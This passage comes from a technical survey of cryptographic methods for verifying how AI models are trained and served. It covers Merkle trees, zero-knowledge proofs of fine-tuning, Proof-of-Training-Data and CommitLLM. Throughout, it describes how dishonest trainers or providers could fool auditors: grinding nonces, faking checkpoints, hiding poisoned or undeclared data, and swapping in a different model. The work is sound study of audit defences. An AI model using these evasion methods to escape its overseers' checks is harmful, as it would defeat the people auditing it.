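parent = H(left ‖ right)
```

Here b is the digit for that level and node is the value the trainer has computed so far. The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1. If b is 1, the sibling goes on the left, as in the eight-batch example. All paths need the same length, since a shorter one would reveal part of the position. A designer can pad the tree until its number of leaves is a power of two and have the trainer prove that the position is below the number of real leaves.

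Proving only that the trainer knows some leaf in the dataset is almost useless on its own, because any trainer that has kept its dataset can do it. The proof becomes useful when it also shows that the same private leaf was used in a training step, so that the trainer can't prove membership for one batch and train on another.

The proof must also actually be zero-knowledge. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" for any succinct proof, meaning one that is short and quick to check. A succinct proof can still leak information about the private values.

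### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, an October 2025 preprint, describes the most detailed scheme of this kind for language models. It uses LoRA, a method that leaves each of the model's large weight tables W unchanged and adds a small correction, BA. Training changes only B and A, which are narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow dimension (the rank) is 8, B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

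Each leaf of the dataset tree covers an example, its label and its metadata. For every training step, the trainer proves a statement with these parts:

| Public | Private |
|---|---|
| Root over the dataset | Examples, labels and metadata in the batch |
| Hash of the starting model | Merkle paths, if the positions are hidden |
| Hash of the declared rules (the manifest) | Weights that training changes |
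| Hashes of the model before and after the step | Gradients and optimiser state |

Each step proof is therefore a continuity proof like those described earlier.

The scheme has two ways of choosing a batch. In public sampling, a shared seed and the step number determine the positions, so anyone can recalculate them. The trainer reveals the Merkle paths for those positions but not the examples. Because the leaves have no salt, anyone can test guesses at their contents. In private sampling, the positions and paths stay hidden inside the proof.

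Private sampling adds little work. According to the preprint, it raises proving time from 16.8 to 17.9 seconds per step and the size of a step proof from 220 to 238 KB. The path calculation is also small. A batch of 64 examples from a dataset of 200,000 needs 64 paths of 18 hashes, or about 86,000 constraints at the 2026 zkVM design's figure of 75 per Poseidon hash (calculated).

#### Could the trainer pick convenient examples?

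An auditor would notice if the trainer used the wrong positions under public sampling, but not under private sampling. With private sampling, a membership proof alone would let the trainer use the same example at every step, because that example is in the dataset. The proof must therefore also show that the trainer followed a fair selection rule.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* runs the batch selection inside the proof. A random number generator picks the positions for every batch of the run, starting from a secret value called a nonce that the trainer never reveals.

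But the preprint doesn't specify who chooses the nonce, and it doesn't require the trainer to commit to one before training. A trainer could try many nonces and keep the one that produces the batches it prefers. Suppose a short run draws 1,000 examples at random and the trainer wants to avoid 1% of the dataset. About one nonce in 23,000 does this (calculated), and the trainer can test each nonce by running only the random number generator, without any training. Over 10,000 draws the odds fall to about 1 in 10^44, so long runs are much harder to manipulate this way. If a run uses every example exactly once, the nonce affects only their order.

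The auditor could close the gap by contributing to the seed. This repair is not in the preprint:

```
1. The trainer publishes the dataset root and H(k ‖ r), keeping k and r secret.
2. The auditor publishes a random value a.
3. Every step proof shows that seed = H(k ‖ a) and that the batch follows from it.
```

The trainer can't choose the seed because it fixed k before it saw a, and the auditor can't calculate the positions because it doesn't know k. The auditor would also have to record every restart, because otherwise the trainer could abandon a seed it didn't like and start again with a new k.

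The preprint also alternates private sampling with public periods, for example every tenth epoch (an epoch is usually one pass over the dataset). Outsiders can fully check the selection in the public periods, but these checks provide little evidence about the private ones because a trainer knows in advance which periods are public.

#### Quotas

A data policy might limit how much medical text a model sees. The scheme lets the trainer prove that it stayed within such a limit without revealing which medical examples it used. In the preprint's notation:

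```
Σ M·e_t ≤ γ     (summed over the steps t of an epoch)
```

The vector e_t has a 1 for every example in batch t and a 0 for every other example. The table M assigns examples to categories, and γ lists the upper limit for each category. Suppose the third and sixth of eight examples are medical and the rest are general. If one batch contains the first and third examples and the next contains the third and eighth, the totals are two general and two medical. The third example counts twice because the sum counts every use of an example.

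Proving an inequality takes an extra step because numbers inside a proof wrap around at a large prime p. A trainer that exceeded its ceiling by one would have a remaining allowance of −1, which appears as p − 1. The trainer therefore adds a range proof, which shows that the remaining allowance is a small non-negative number.

The preprint sets ceilings of 600 medical and 900 financial examples per epoch and reports no violations. But the categories come from metadata tags, so the ceilings are only as reliable as the tagging. Meeting a ceiling also doesn't prove that the trainer used any data of that type, since a trainer that used none would meet it too.

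#### The reported results and their problems

The tests used two mixtures of instructions and responses, one of 200,000 in English and one of 120,000 in English and Chinese. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with up to four GPUs. Doubling the sequence length at rank 8 raised the time to 40 seconds. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2% to 3% because the scheme replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point ones and approximates some functions.

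| What the proof covers | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 220 KB | 7.6 ms |
| 10,000 steps | 2.6 MB | 132 ms |
| Whole run | 4.1 MB | 181 ms |

Nobody can reproduce these figures from the preprint because it doesn't name the base model or the proof software, and it gives no link to the promised scripts and containers.

Some of the figures are also hard to believe. The preprint claims that the number of constraints depends mainly on how many weights the trainer changes, plus a term for attention. But calculating the gradients for B and A requires running the whole model forward and sending error signals back through it, including the unchanged tables. A single table with 4,096 rows and columns requires 34 billion multiplications for 2,048 tokens (calculated), yet the preprint puts a step for one attention block at a few million constraints. Some proof systems can check a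 matrix product without a constraint for every multiplication, but the preprint doesn't explain how it would do this.

A year later, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reported taking 41 to 59 seconds to prove only the main forward-pass operations, on 512 tokens, for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Proving a whole training step on 2,048 tokens in 16.8 seconds would be a large advance over that, unless the unnamed model is much smaller.

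The tolerance is a more serious problem. The scheme accepts a new weight if it lies within a set distance of the calculated value. This distance includes the error allowed for softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), 0.003 by default. At a learning rate of 0.0002, a common choice for LoRA, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.0002 per step. Taken literally, the scheme would let a trainer shift each weight 15 times that far from the calculated value, in either direction.

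The step counts don't match either. One pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the preprint's epoch proofs cover 10,000. The design is a useful guide to what a proof of fine-tuning should include, but its measurements deserve little weight until someone publishes working code.

### Kaizen: each proof confirms the one before

If each training step has its own 220 KB proof, 10,000 steps produce 2.2 GB of proofs, and the auditor has to check them all. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with Kaizen, a system whose final proof stays the same size however long training lasts.

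The trainer commits to its dataset and starting model. After each step (an iteration, in their terms), it publishes a commitment to the new weights and a proof with two parts:

```
proof_t shows that
   the weights in Com_t follow from those in Com_t−1 on data from the committed dataset
   and proof_t−1 is valid
```

The proofs are recursive, so the auditor needs to check only the last one. Neither party has to fix the number of steps in advance.

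The trainer has to run the auditor's checking program inside the new proof to confirm the previous one, which can take more work than proving the training step. Much of that work is checking polynomial commitments, which Kaizen uses in its proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that Kaizen combines these checks across steps to reduce the work.

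Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested Kaizen on a version of VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million weights and batches of 16 images. Proving each training step took 15 minutes, which was 24 times faster than using general-purpose recursive proofs. The final proof is 1.63 MB, and an auditor can check it in 130 milliseconds. Srivastava and colleagues note that this network is smaller than the original VGG-11, and they say their own replay method is about 220 times more efficient on the same task.

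Kaizen solves the auditor's problem, but the trainer still has to prove every step. One pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard small dataset, takes 3,125 steps at a batch size of 16. Proving them would take about 33 days (calculated).

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites Kaizen as a forerunner but misnames Kaizen's first two authors, Kasra Abbaszadeh and Christodoulos Pappas, as Pegah Abbaszadeh and George J. Pappas. The error is small, but it is another reason to be careful with that preprint's details.

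### SUMMER: combining steps in a tree

A chain of proofs is slow to build because the trainer can't finish the proof for step 1,000 before the one for step 999. With a tree, the trainer avoids this wait by proving all the steps separately and then combining neighbouring proofs in pairs, so 1,000 steps need only ten rounds of combining. Each combined proof must show that both halves are valid and that the second half starts from the model the first ended with. The current version of the Kaizen paper also tests this kind of tree.

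*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses Merkle trees to combine the commitments and proofs from each step. It covers recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a summary, called the hidden state, of the items so far. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a proof must show that each hidden state follows from the previous one and that the gradient sums the contributions from all positions.

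A Merkle root over 1,000 proofs would commit the trainer to those proofs, but it would not show that any of them is valid. Li and Fan therefore also compose the proofs recursively.

In tests on a character-level network with 12 million weights, SUMMER took 70.1 seconds to prove a training step, 8.5 times faster than the recursive method used for comparison. The final proof is 165 KB, a tenth of the size of Kaizen's, but the comparison is rough because the two systems prove training for different kinds of network. An auditor can check SUMMER's proof in 20 milliseconds.

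### Merkle trees or polynomial commitments

A Merkle tree suits an auditor who wants to check a few stored items. Proofs of training must also check calculations on entire tables, and most designers use polynomial commitments for this. The reason is a method called the sumcheck protocol, which a small example can illustrate.

Suppose the trainer claims that the lists (3, 5) and (2, 4) have the inner product 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind. Each list defines a straight line that passes through its two values at x = 0 and x = 1:

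```
A(x) = 3 + 2x
B(x) = 2 + 2x
g(x) = A(x) · B(x) = 6 + 10x + 4x²
```

The trainer sends g, and the auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. The auditor then picks a random x, say 10, and asks for A(10) and B(10). The trainer answers 23 and 22, and their product, 506, equals g(10). A trainer that claimed 27 would have to send a different quadratic, which could agree with the true one at no more than two values of x. If the auditor picks from about 2^255 possible values, that trainer has almost no chance of passing.

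The auditor needs proof that 23 and 22 are the right values for the committed lists. A Merkle tree can prove only the stored values, at x = 0 and x = 1, so the auditor would have to open every leaf to calculate the value at x = 10. A polynomial commitment fixes the whole polynomial and allows a short proof of its value at any point. Longer lists use more variables, and each variable adds a round of checking. *VeriLoRA* uses this method to check whole matrix products.

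Sumcheck can expose a single wrong entry in a large matrix, which the sampling in the 2026 zkVM design would probably miss. But sumcheck needs exact arithmetic, because GPU rounding breaks its equations just as it breaks Freivalds' algorithm. The choice of commitment therefore depends largely on the number format. Schemes built on sumcheck convert the model to integers, while the zkVM design keeps the GPU's floating-point numbers and relies on Merkle paths and sampling.

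Some polynomial commitments can also be added together, which hashes cannot. *zkDL* builds on Pedersen commitments, which multiply each number by its own fixed point on an elliptic curve and add a random term to hide the result. In the earlier gradient-descent example, the weights were 0.50 and −0.20, and the learning rate times the gradients gave −0.01 and 0.05. Multiplied by 100 to make them whole numbers, they give:

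```
Com(50, −20) = 50·P1 − 20·P2 + r·Q
Com(−1, 5)   = −1·P1 +  5·P2 + s·Q
Difference   = 51·P1 − 25·P2 + (r − s)·Q = Com(51, −25)
```

An auditor could calculate the commitment to the new weights from the commitments to the old weights and the gradient, without seeing any weights. This works only for plain gradient descent in exact arithmetic. It fails for Adam, which also squares the gradients and divides by a square root.

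KZG, a common polynomial commitment, has very short commitments and openings but needs public parameters generated from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge openings. The Hyrax commitment in *zkDL* needs no such secret, but its size grows with the square root of the size of the data. At 32 bytes per curve point, a commitment to 405 billion weights would be about 20 MB (calculated), compared with 32 bytes for a Merkle root. Both schemes also rely on curve arithmetic, which takes far longer than ordinary hashing.

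The two types overlap. Some proof systems build a polynomial commitment from a Merkle tree over many values of the polynomial, including values at points that the original data don't cover. This avoids the secret number but makes the proofs larger.

A designer can also combine commitment types. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a Merkle tree for the examples, because a batch opens only a few of them, and a Pedersen or KZG commitment for the quota counters, because a quota is a sum. Combining types can add work if the trainer has to recompute one commitment inside a proof system designed for another. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes checking commitments to models and data as a separate bottleneck. It lists two systems that address this, Apollo for KZG commitments and Artemis for any polynomial commitment that can be added.

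### How large a model has anyone proved?

| Scheme | Main commitments | What it proves | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Polynomial, over tensors from many steps | Training of all weights | 8-layer network, 10 million weights |
| Kaizen | Polynomial, combined across steps | Training of all weights | Simplified VGG-11, 10 million weights |
| SUMMER | Merkle trees over each step's commitments and proofs | Training of all weights | Recurrent network, 12 million weights |
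| VeriLoRA | Polynomial, over tensors and lookup tables | LoRA fine-tuning | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Merkle tree over examples, Pedersen or KZG for quotas | LoRA fine-tuning | Not named |

SUMMER's network is the largest in this section for which anyone has proved training of all the weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 34,000 times as many weights. VeriLoRA's figure of 13 billion is not directly comparable, because almost all of those weights stay fixed.

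Proving time varies widely even between models of the same size. *zkDL* takes less than a second per batch of 64, compared with Kaizen's 15 minutes per batch of 16. *zkDL* stacks the tensors from many steps and proves them together, so it never has to check one proof inside another, but the trainer must keep the data from all those steps until it makes the proof. The networks also differ, so the stacking accounts for only part of the gap.

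Proving a long training run takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead prove a property of the finished model. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove that a model is close to the best possible solution. This requires a problem with a well-defined optimum, which language model training generally doesn't have.

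Liang and colleagues have the trainer commit to its finished weights before the auditor reveals a set of test sequences, then prove how well the committed model predicts them. The amount of proving work doesn't depend on the length of training, and the main operations took 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights. But the proof doesn't cover the dataset or the training steps, so a trainer that used undeclared data could pass as easily as an honest one.

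## Whether the committed data were used and other data left out

A Merkle path proves that a batch belongs to the committed dataset, but not that the model learned from that batch or that it learned from nothing else. A trainer could commit to a library of licensed books, train on those and on a pirated collection, and later open any licensed book with a valid path. The trainer could also commit to safety data and never use it.

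Replaying a training step, or proving it in zero knowledge, shows that the trainer used the declared batch at that step. Showing that the trainer used no other data is harder, because undeclared data could enter at any unchecked step or before the declared starting point. Without such evidence, outsiders depend on the trainer's own reports. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that model cards, which publishers write about their own models, can't be assumed accurate if the publisher is malicious.

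### Berghoff's signed record of training

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed an early scheme that records the whole training procedure in a hash tree. Berghoff worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and was mainly concerned with poisoning, in which an attacker adds crafted examples to the training data to manipulate the model. The leaves of the tree contain:

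- the model's design and some metadata
- the training procedure, including its settings and random seeds
- a numbered list of the training examples' hashes
- the numbers of the examples used at each step, in order
- the starting weights

The trainer signs the root. In a complete verification, the auditor checks the signature, rebuilds the root, compares the training data with the list of hashes, and repeats the training. If the repeated training produces the trainer's final weights, then the starting weights, declared data and declared procedure are enough to explain the model.

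As in the 2026 proposal, these checks don't cover where the starting weights came from, so the trainer could have secretly trained them on undeclared data.

A complete verification also takes as much computation as the original run and exposes all the data. Berghoff therefore offers a partial version, in which the tree also covers checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the trainer records the weights, the number of steps so far, and the examples it used before the next checkpoint. The auditor replays only a random selection of the stretches between checkpoints, using only the data from those stretches. Each successful replay provides direct evidence only about the stretch replayed.

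A random sample can easily miss a few false stretches. If 5 of 2,500 stretches are false and 50 are checked, the cheating goes unnoticed 90% of the time.

Berghoff also describes a stronger attack, in which the trainer lies about the number of steps. A stretch declared as 100 steps could contain 10,000 steps on poisoned data. One false stretch would be enough for the attack, and the auditor in this example would have only a 2% chance of picking it (calculated). The auditor could favour stretches in which the weights moved unusually far, but the trainer could falsify neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change out.

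Even a complete verification doesn't show that the data are harmless. If the trainer lists a poisoned example honestly, every check succeeds.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address the problem of the starting weights and look for checks that take less computation than replay. They define a Proof-of-Training-Data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince an auditor which data produced a given set of weights. In their version, the trainer gives the auditor a full training transcript containing the dataset, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which the auditor must keep secret.

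A trainer could try to deceive the auditor with checkpoints that no real run produced, or look for a second dataset that leads to the same final weights and claim to have used that one.

#### A seed that depends on the data

To prevent the second kind of cheating, Choi and colleagues make the trainer calculate its random seed from the dataset:

```
s = H( H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ … ‖ H(dn) ‖ s_rand )
```

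Here d1 to dn are the training examples, and s_rand is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Choi and colleagues suggest replacing this flat list with a Merkle tree, so that a trainer could reveal only the examples an auditor needs.

An attacker can design examples whose gradients push a model towards chosen weights, but only if it knows what the model's weights will be when it trains on those examples. Changing even one example changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the examples, so examples designed for the old weights no longer work. Deriving the starting weights from the seed also stops a trainer from declaring a secretly trained model as its starting point, because the auditor can recompute those weights.

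This protection rests on an informal argument, not a mathematical guarantee. Choi and colleagues argue that training a large network can produce a vast number of different sets of weights, so finding a seed that leads to a particular set should be infeasible. They note that the argument fails for simple linear models, which reach nearly the same weights from any starting point.

#### Testing for brief overfitting

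To detect made-up checkpoints, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. They measure this by comparing the model's loss on an example with its average loss on validation examples, which the trainer has held out of training:

```
M(d, W) = average validation loss − loss on example d
jump    = M(d, W_i) − M(d, W_i−1)
```

W_i is the checkpoint after the i-th segment of training. Suppose the loss on an example falls from 3.25 at W_{i-1} to 3.05 at W_i, while the average validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.18. M, the average validation loss minus the loss on the example, rises from −0.05 to 0.13, a jump of 0.18. Most examples from the segment should show a larger jump than examples from elsewhere in the run.

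The auditor can therefore sample examples that the trainer claims to have used in a segment and count how many jump by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the claimed order is false, about half should. If 70 out of 100 do, the odds of that by chance are about 1 in 25,000 (calculated).

A similar test estimates how much declared data the trainer skipped. Its threshold is the jump that 10% of validation examples fall below. Skipped examples should behave like validation examples, so if the trainer skipped half of a segment, at least 5% of the whole segment should fall below the threshold. If only 1% does, the trainer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

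#### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights.

| Attack | What the trainer does | How the auditor detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model shows no trace of the earlier segments' data |
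| Interpolation | Fills that gap with averages of the two models | The invented checkpoints show no overfitting to their claimed data |
| Addition | Trains on extra, undeclared data | The weights change unusually far in that segment, and a replay doesn't match |
| Subtraction | Skips some of the declared data | Too many of the claimed examples behave like validation examples |

The overfitting test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't have the undeclared examples. To detect an addition, the auditor must find the right segment and replay it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the smallest addition was computer code equal to 5% of one segment. A segment contains about 490 million tokens, so this was about 25 million tokens, the length of a few hundred books. Choi and colleagues say that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments, and that it can't yet detect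 copyright violations or planted backdoors.

A trainer can also combine attacks by replacing some declared examples with undeclared ones. The number of examples then stays the same, and the unusual change in the weights may disappear, so the auditor has to rely on the subtraction test. That test distinguished honest GPT-2 segments from ones with 5% of the data missing, but it worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model. On the largest Pythia model, with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, the auditor could only establish that no more than about 5% of the data was missing, even when none was.

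#### What the 1.3% figure includes

Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The auditor measures the loss on four samples per segment, each 1% of the segment's size. Measuring the loss on an example takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%.

The figure excludes replay, which the auditor needs to confirm that a trainer added data. The GPT-2 run has 18 segments, so replaying one adds another 5.6% (calculated). The full protocol also replays some random segments, because no segment would stand out if a trainer added data to all of them.

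#### Evidence since 2023

Later research casts doubt on the replay step, which accepts a segment if the recomputed weights are close enough to the declared ones. In *OVIG*'s tests, this kind of distance check missed attacks over long segments. *SciCheck* did not test overfitting, but it fooled other statistical detectors, which is a reason not to rely on the overfitting test without replay.

The overfitting test does avoid one problem found in membership inference, the practice of guessing from a finished model whether a record was in its training data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) reviews work by Maini and colleagues in which apparently successful methods did no better than guessing when the seen and unseen texts came from the same source. Those methods had been detecting differences between older and newer text. Choi and colleagues take their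 validation examples from the same shuffled dataset as the training examples and compare the model before and after each segment.

The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the data aren't known in advance and can't determine the seed. The overfitting became clearer as the Pythia models grew, but the largest one tested had 1 billion weights, far below frontier scale.

### Proving that a record is absent

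A publisher may want proof that its book is not in the training data, and a person may want proof that a developer has deleted their records. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel et al., 2022) cites research showing that users can't tell from the weights alone whether a model has unlearned their data. Either proof therefore has to come from a record of the data and the training.

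An ordinary Merkle tree doesn't allow a short proof that a record is absent. A Merkle path shows only what is at one position, and the record could be at any other, so the trainer would have to open every leaf.

#### Two neighbours in a sorted tree

Sorting the records by their hashes solves this. Suppose eight records have two-digit hashes, and each leaf contains one of them:

```
position    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
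hash       04   17   23   38   51   66   79   92
```

The publisher's book has the hash 42. The trainer opens the fourth and fifth leaves, which contain 38 and 51. The auditor checks both paths against the root and confirms that the positions are consecutive. Since the list is sorted, 42 would have to be between these two leaves, so it is not in the list. To check both leaves, the auditor needs only four other hashes, h3, h12, h6 and h78, and can compute the rest. For a billion records, two full paths take less than 2 KB.

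The proof works only if the whole tree is sorted. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could put 42 after 92, at a ninth position, and still open 38 and 51 as neighbours. Someone must check the order of all the leaves, directly or with a zero-knowledge proof. Checking random pairs of neighbours would probably miss a single misplaced record. Sorting doesn't interfere with training, because the shuffling seed determines the order in which the model sees the data.

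#### An empty slot in a sparse tree

A sparse Merkle tree has a slot for every possible hash. With three-bit hashes there are eight slots, from 000 to 111. If the dataset's records have the hashes 001, 011 and 110, the trainer can prove that a record with hash 100 is absent by opening slot 100 and showing that it contains the agreed value for "empty".

With 256-bit hashes, the tree has 2^256 slots, far too many to store. But all empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the trainer stores only the branches that contain records. A full path has 256 hashes, but in a tree with a billion records, usually only about 30 belong to non-empty branches, and the auditor can calculate the rest.

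Each record's hash determines its slot, so nobody has to check a global order. Whenever the auditor opens a training record, it must still confirm that the record is in the right slot. Otherwise, the trainer could train on a forbidden record stored in another slot.

#### Exact matches only

Both kinds of tree can prove only that one exact string of bytes is absent. Adding a space to the end of a book changes its hash, so the trainer could include the altered copy and truthfully prove that the original is absent. The trainer could also prove this after splitting the book into training sequences, because no leaf would contain the whole book.

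The parties can agree to remove formatting differences before hashing and to look up short passages instead of whole books. This catches accidental variations and many partial copies, but not paraphrases or translations. A proof of absence is therefore more useful for fixed records, such as database entries, than for the ideas or wording in a text. The proof covers only the committed dataset, so the auditor still needs evidence that the trainer used nothing else.

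### Proving overlap between two private datasets

Sharma, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. Showing the records to an auditor might itself break European data protection law. The thesis proposes a protocol in which the bank and the trainer both commit to their data, and the auditor learns which of the trainer's records also belong to the bank:

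1. Before training, the bank calculates a 48-byte commitment to each of its records. It puts these into a tree and publishes the root on a public ledger.
2. The trainer publishes two sets of commitments to its training table, one for each column and one for each row.
3. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that it carried out each training step correctly, using the column commitments.
4. The bank reads the row commitments and proves, for each one, whether it is in the bank's tree. The auditor checks these proofs against the bank's root.

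The same record always gives the same row commitment, so the bank and the trainer get matching values without exchanging any data. The bank's tree is a zero-knowledge set, a construction by Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian. As in a sparse tree, each entry's hash determines its slot, and an empty slot proves that the entry is absent. The nodes contain hiding commitments, so a proof about one entry reveals nothing about the others.

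The order of publication protects the trainer too. If the bank could publish its root last, it could copy the trainer's row commitments into its own tree and claim that every record was stolen.

#### Results

Sharma tested the protocol on linear and logistic regression, two simple models with one weight per input feature plus a constant. The data came from a Taiwanese bank's credit card customers, with 23 features per record. Between 5% and 100% of the 4,096 training records came from the bank's private data. The auditor identified all of these and flagged none of the others. This shows the protocol works when everyone follows it, but Sharma didn't test any forged proofs.

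With 256 records and 23 features, proving a training step took about 3 seconds and produced an 80 KB proof, which the auditor checked in half a second. Each membership proof is 20 KB. The thesis reports different times for checking one, from 3.7 to 7.9 milliseconds, with 4.5 as the headline figure. At 4.5 milliseconds each, checking a billion records would take one processor core about 52 days, and the proofs would take up 20 TB (calculated).

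#### What a dishonest trainer could still do

The main weakness is that nothing proves the column commitments and the row commitments describe the same data. A trainer could train on stolen records, commit to them by column, and publish row commitments to a different, clean dataset. Both sets of proofs would pass. Sharma states as an assumption that the data are the same, and makes proving this the top priority for future work. A company that stole data has a strong incentive to violate the assumption, so a finding of no overlap is not yet good evidence of innocence.

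The match must also be exact. Changing a customer's bill enough to alter its encoded value, or scaling a feature differently, produces a different commitment. A thief could therefore avoid a match by making small changes to every record, while keeping the data nearly as useful for training.

The overlap also shows only that records are in the committed table, not that the trainer used them. The trainer hides which records it used at each step by committing to a selector with a 1 for each record in the batch and a 0 for every other record. The auditor compares the whole committed table with the bank's tree, so the overlap can include records that were never in a batch.

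The auditor's algorithm also doesn't check that the selector contains only zeros and ones. If there are more records than features, a trainer that can use other numbers can usually weight the records to produce any gradient it wants. The proof would then be weak evidence of how the committed data shaped the model. A proof that every entry is 0 or 1, and that the entries add up to the batch size, would prevent this.

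## Checking the weights of a deployed model: CommitLLM and Modelwrap

Evidence about a training run is of little use to customers if the company then serves them a different model. Customers see only a hosted model's replies, which would still look competent if the provider routed some requests to a smaller model or rounded the weights to fewer digits (quantisation) to save memory. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have the same problem, because they can't confirm that the model they tested is the one now in use.

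Replies alone are poor evidence of which model a server is running. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, statistical tests on the text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions. Tests that use the model's token probabilities fail because an honest server's probabilities also vary from run to run.

CommitLLM and Modelwrap, both from 2026, start from a Merkle root over the weights. CommitLLM lets a client check a sample of the calculations behind a reply, and Modelwrap checks every block of weights as the server reads it from disk. Both checks are easier than auditing training. The weights stay the same from one request to the next, so one root serves for every check, and there is no backward pass, optimiser state or chain of steps to verify.

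### CommitLLM: checking a sample of the calculations

LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* is a protocol for models whose weights anyone can download. Federico Carrone, Diego Kingston, Manuel Puebla and Mauro Toscano developed it in a collaboration between the company LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (2026) in Buenos Aires, which announced it in April. The protocol has four stages:

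1. The client builds a key from the public weights. The key contains a Merkle root, the model's configuration and some secret vectors for checking multiplications.
2. The provider runs the model normally, keeps some intermediate values, and returns a short receipt with the reply. The receipt commits it to those values, the prompt, the settings, the random numbers used to pick tokens, and the length of the reply.
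3. If the client wants an audit, it names the token positions and layers it wants to see, and the provider opens the values for them.
4. The client checks the opened values on an ordinary processor.

The provider has to issue the receipt before the client requests an audit. Otherwise, it could answer everyone with a cheap model and run the real one only when a client asked for evidence. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), which describes another way to detect substituted models, uses the same order for this reason.

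#### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

CommitLLM uses Freivalds' algorithm to check the result y when the model multiplies a weight table W by a list of numbers x. The algorithm can't be used for ordinary training because GPUs round their results, but the models tested with CommitLLM multiply 8-bit integers, whose sums are exact.

The client picks a secret vector r and calculates v = r·W in advance. In a small example:

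```
W = | 1  2 |      r = (7, 2)
    | 3  4 |      v = (7×1 + 2×3, 7×2 + 2×4) = (13, 22)

The provider opens:   x = (5, 6)   and   y = (17, 39)
The client checks:    v·x = 13×5 + 22×6 = 197
                      r·y = 7×17 + 2×39 = 197
```

If the provider had used other weights and got (17, 40), the second line would give 199 and the check would fail.

*Maverick* (2026) notes that Freivalds' algorithm normally saves nothing when W multiplies a single list, because calculating v takes as much work as calculating y. But in CommitLLM the weights are fixed, so the client can reuse v for every token. For a table of 16,384 by 53,248 numbers, like the one in Llama 3.1 405B, each check would take about 70,000 multiplications instead of 872 million (calculated). During training, v would be out of date after one step.

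The provider must not learn r. If it knew that r was (7, 2), it could return (19, 32), which also gives 197. If r is secret and drawn at random from a large finite field, a wrong result passes with probability at most one divided by the size of the field. Because r is secret, one client's successful check doesn't prove the result to anyone else, who would have to build a separate key or trust that client.

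Merkle paths have a small role in checking the weights. The model first looks up each token's row in a table called the embedding. A single path can show that the provider used the right row, so the client doesn't have to keep the table. The model uses the other tables whole, so opening them leaf by leaf would mean sending all of their contents.

#### Attention and earlier tokens

Between multiplications, the model rescales its results and rounds them back to 8 bits, and the client repeats these steps exactly. The client can't reproduce attention exactly, because GPUs calculate it in 16-bit floating point, so it recalculates attention and accepts the provider's result if it is close enough. In tests on 7- and 8-billion-weight models with more than 1,000 tokens of context, the largest difference was 9 steps on a scale of 256, and over 99.8% of the numbers were within one step. As in *OVIG*,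 the tolerance lets a cheating provider make some small changes.

Attention also uses stored values from all earlier tokens. A routine audit opens only a sample of these, so it provides statistical evidence about the rest. A deep audit opens all of them, along with every layer the client requests.

#### The measured overhead

LambdaClass reports that recording the intermediate values adds 12% to 14% to the time to generate a reply. That figure excludes building and finalising the commitment, which takes longer and currently delays the provider's other work on the reply. The provider also has to store the intermediate values until the audit deadline passes.

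For Llama 70B, the client needs about 1.3 milliseconds per token to check ten layers and about 10 milliseconds per token for a full check. Checking ten layers is enough to detect a different model, because almost all of its results would be wrong. But if the provider changed only one of the model's 80 layers, a random choice of ten would miss the change seven times out of eight (calculated).

The software is still under development. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems lists Llama 70B among the models measured, but the code's documentation gives results for the corrected attention check only on the two smaller models, so it is unclear how well that check works on a large model.

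### Modelwrap: checking each block as the server reads it

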